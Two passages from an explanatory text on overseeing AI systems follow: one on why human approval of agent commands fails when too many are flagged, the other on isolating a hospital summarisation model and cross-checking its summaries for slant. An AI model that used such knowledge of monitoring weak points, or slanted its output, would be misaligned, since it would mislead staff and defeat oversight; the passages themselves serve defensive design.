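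Human confirmation works only if few commands need it. If an agent runs 1,000 commands a day and the rules mark 2% of them as risky, a person can feasibly judge the 20 that result. If the rules mark 30%, that person has 300 to judge and will probably start approving them without reading. Hu and colleagues also suggest using classifiers to screen each action before it runs, which could reduce the number that reach a person.

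The hospital's model does not need to run commands, so its operator can run it without an internet connection or tools. It could then do harm only through the text of its summaries. To guard against slanted summaries, staff could compare a sample with the original notes, making sure the sample covers every commonly prescribed drug. They could also have an unrelated model from another developer summarise the same notes, and look into any drug on which the two regularly disagree.
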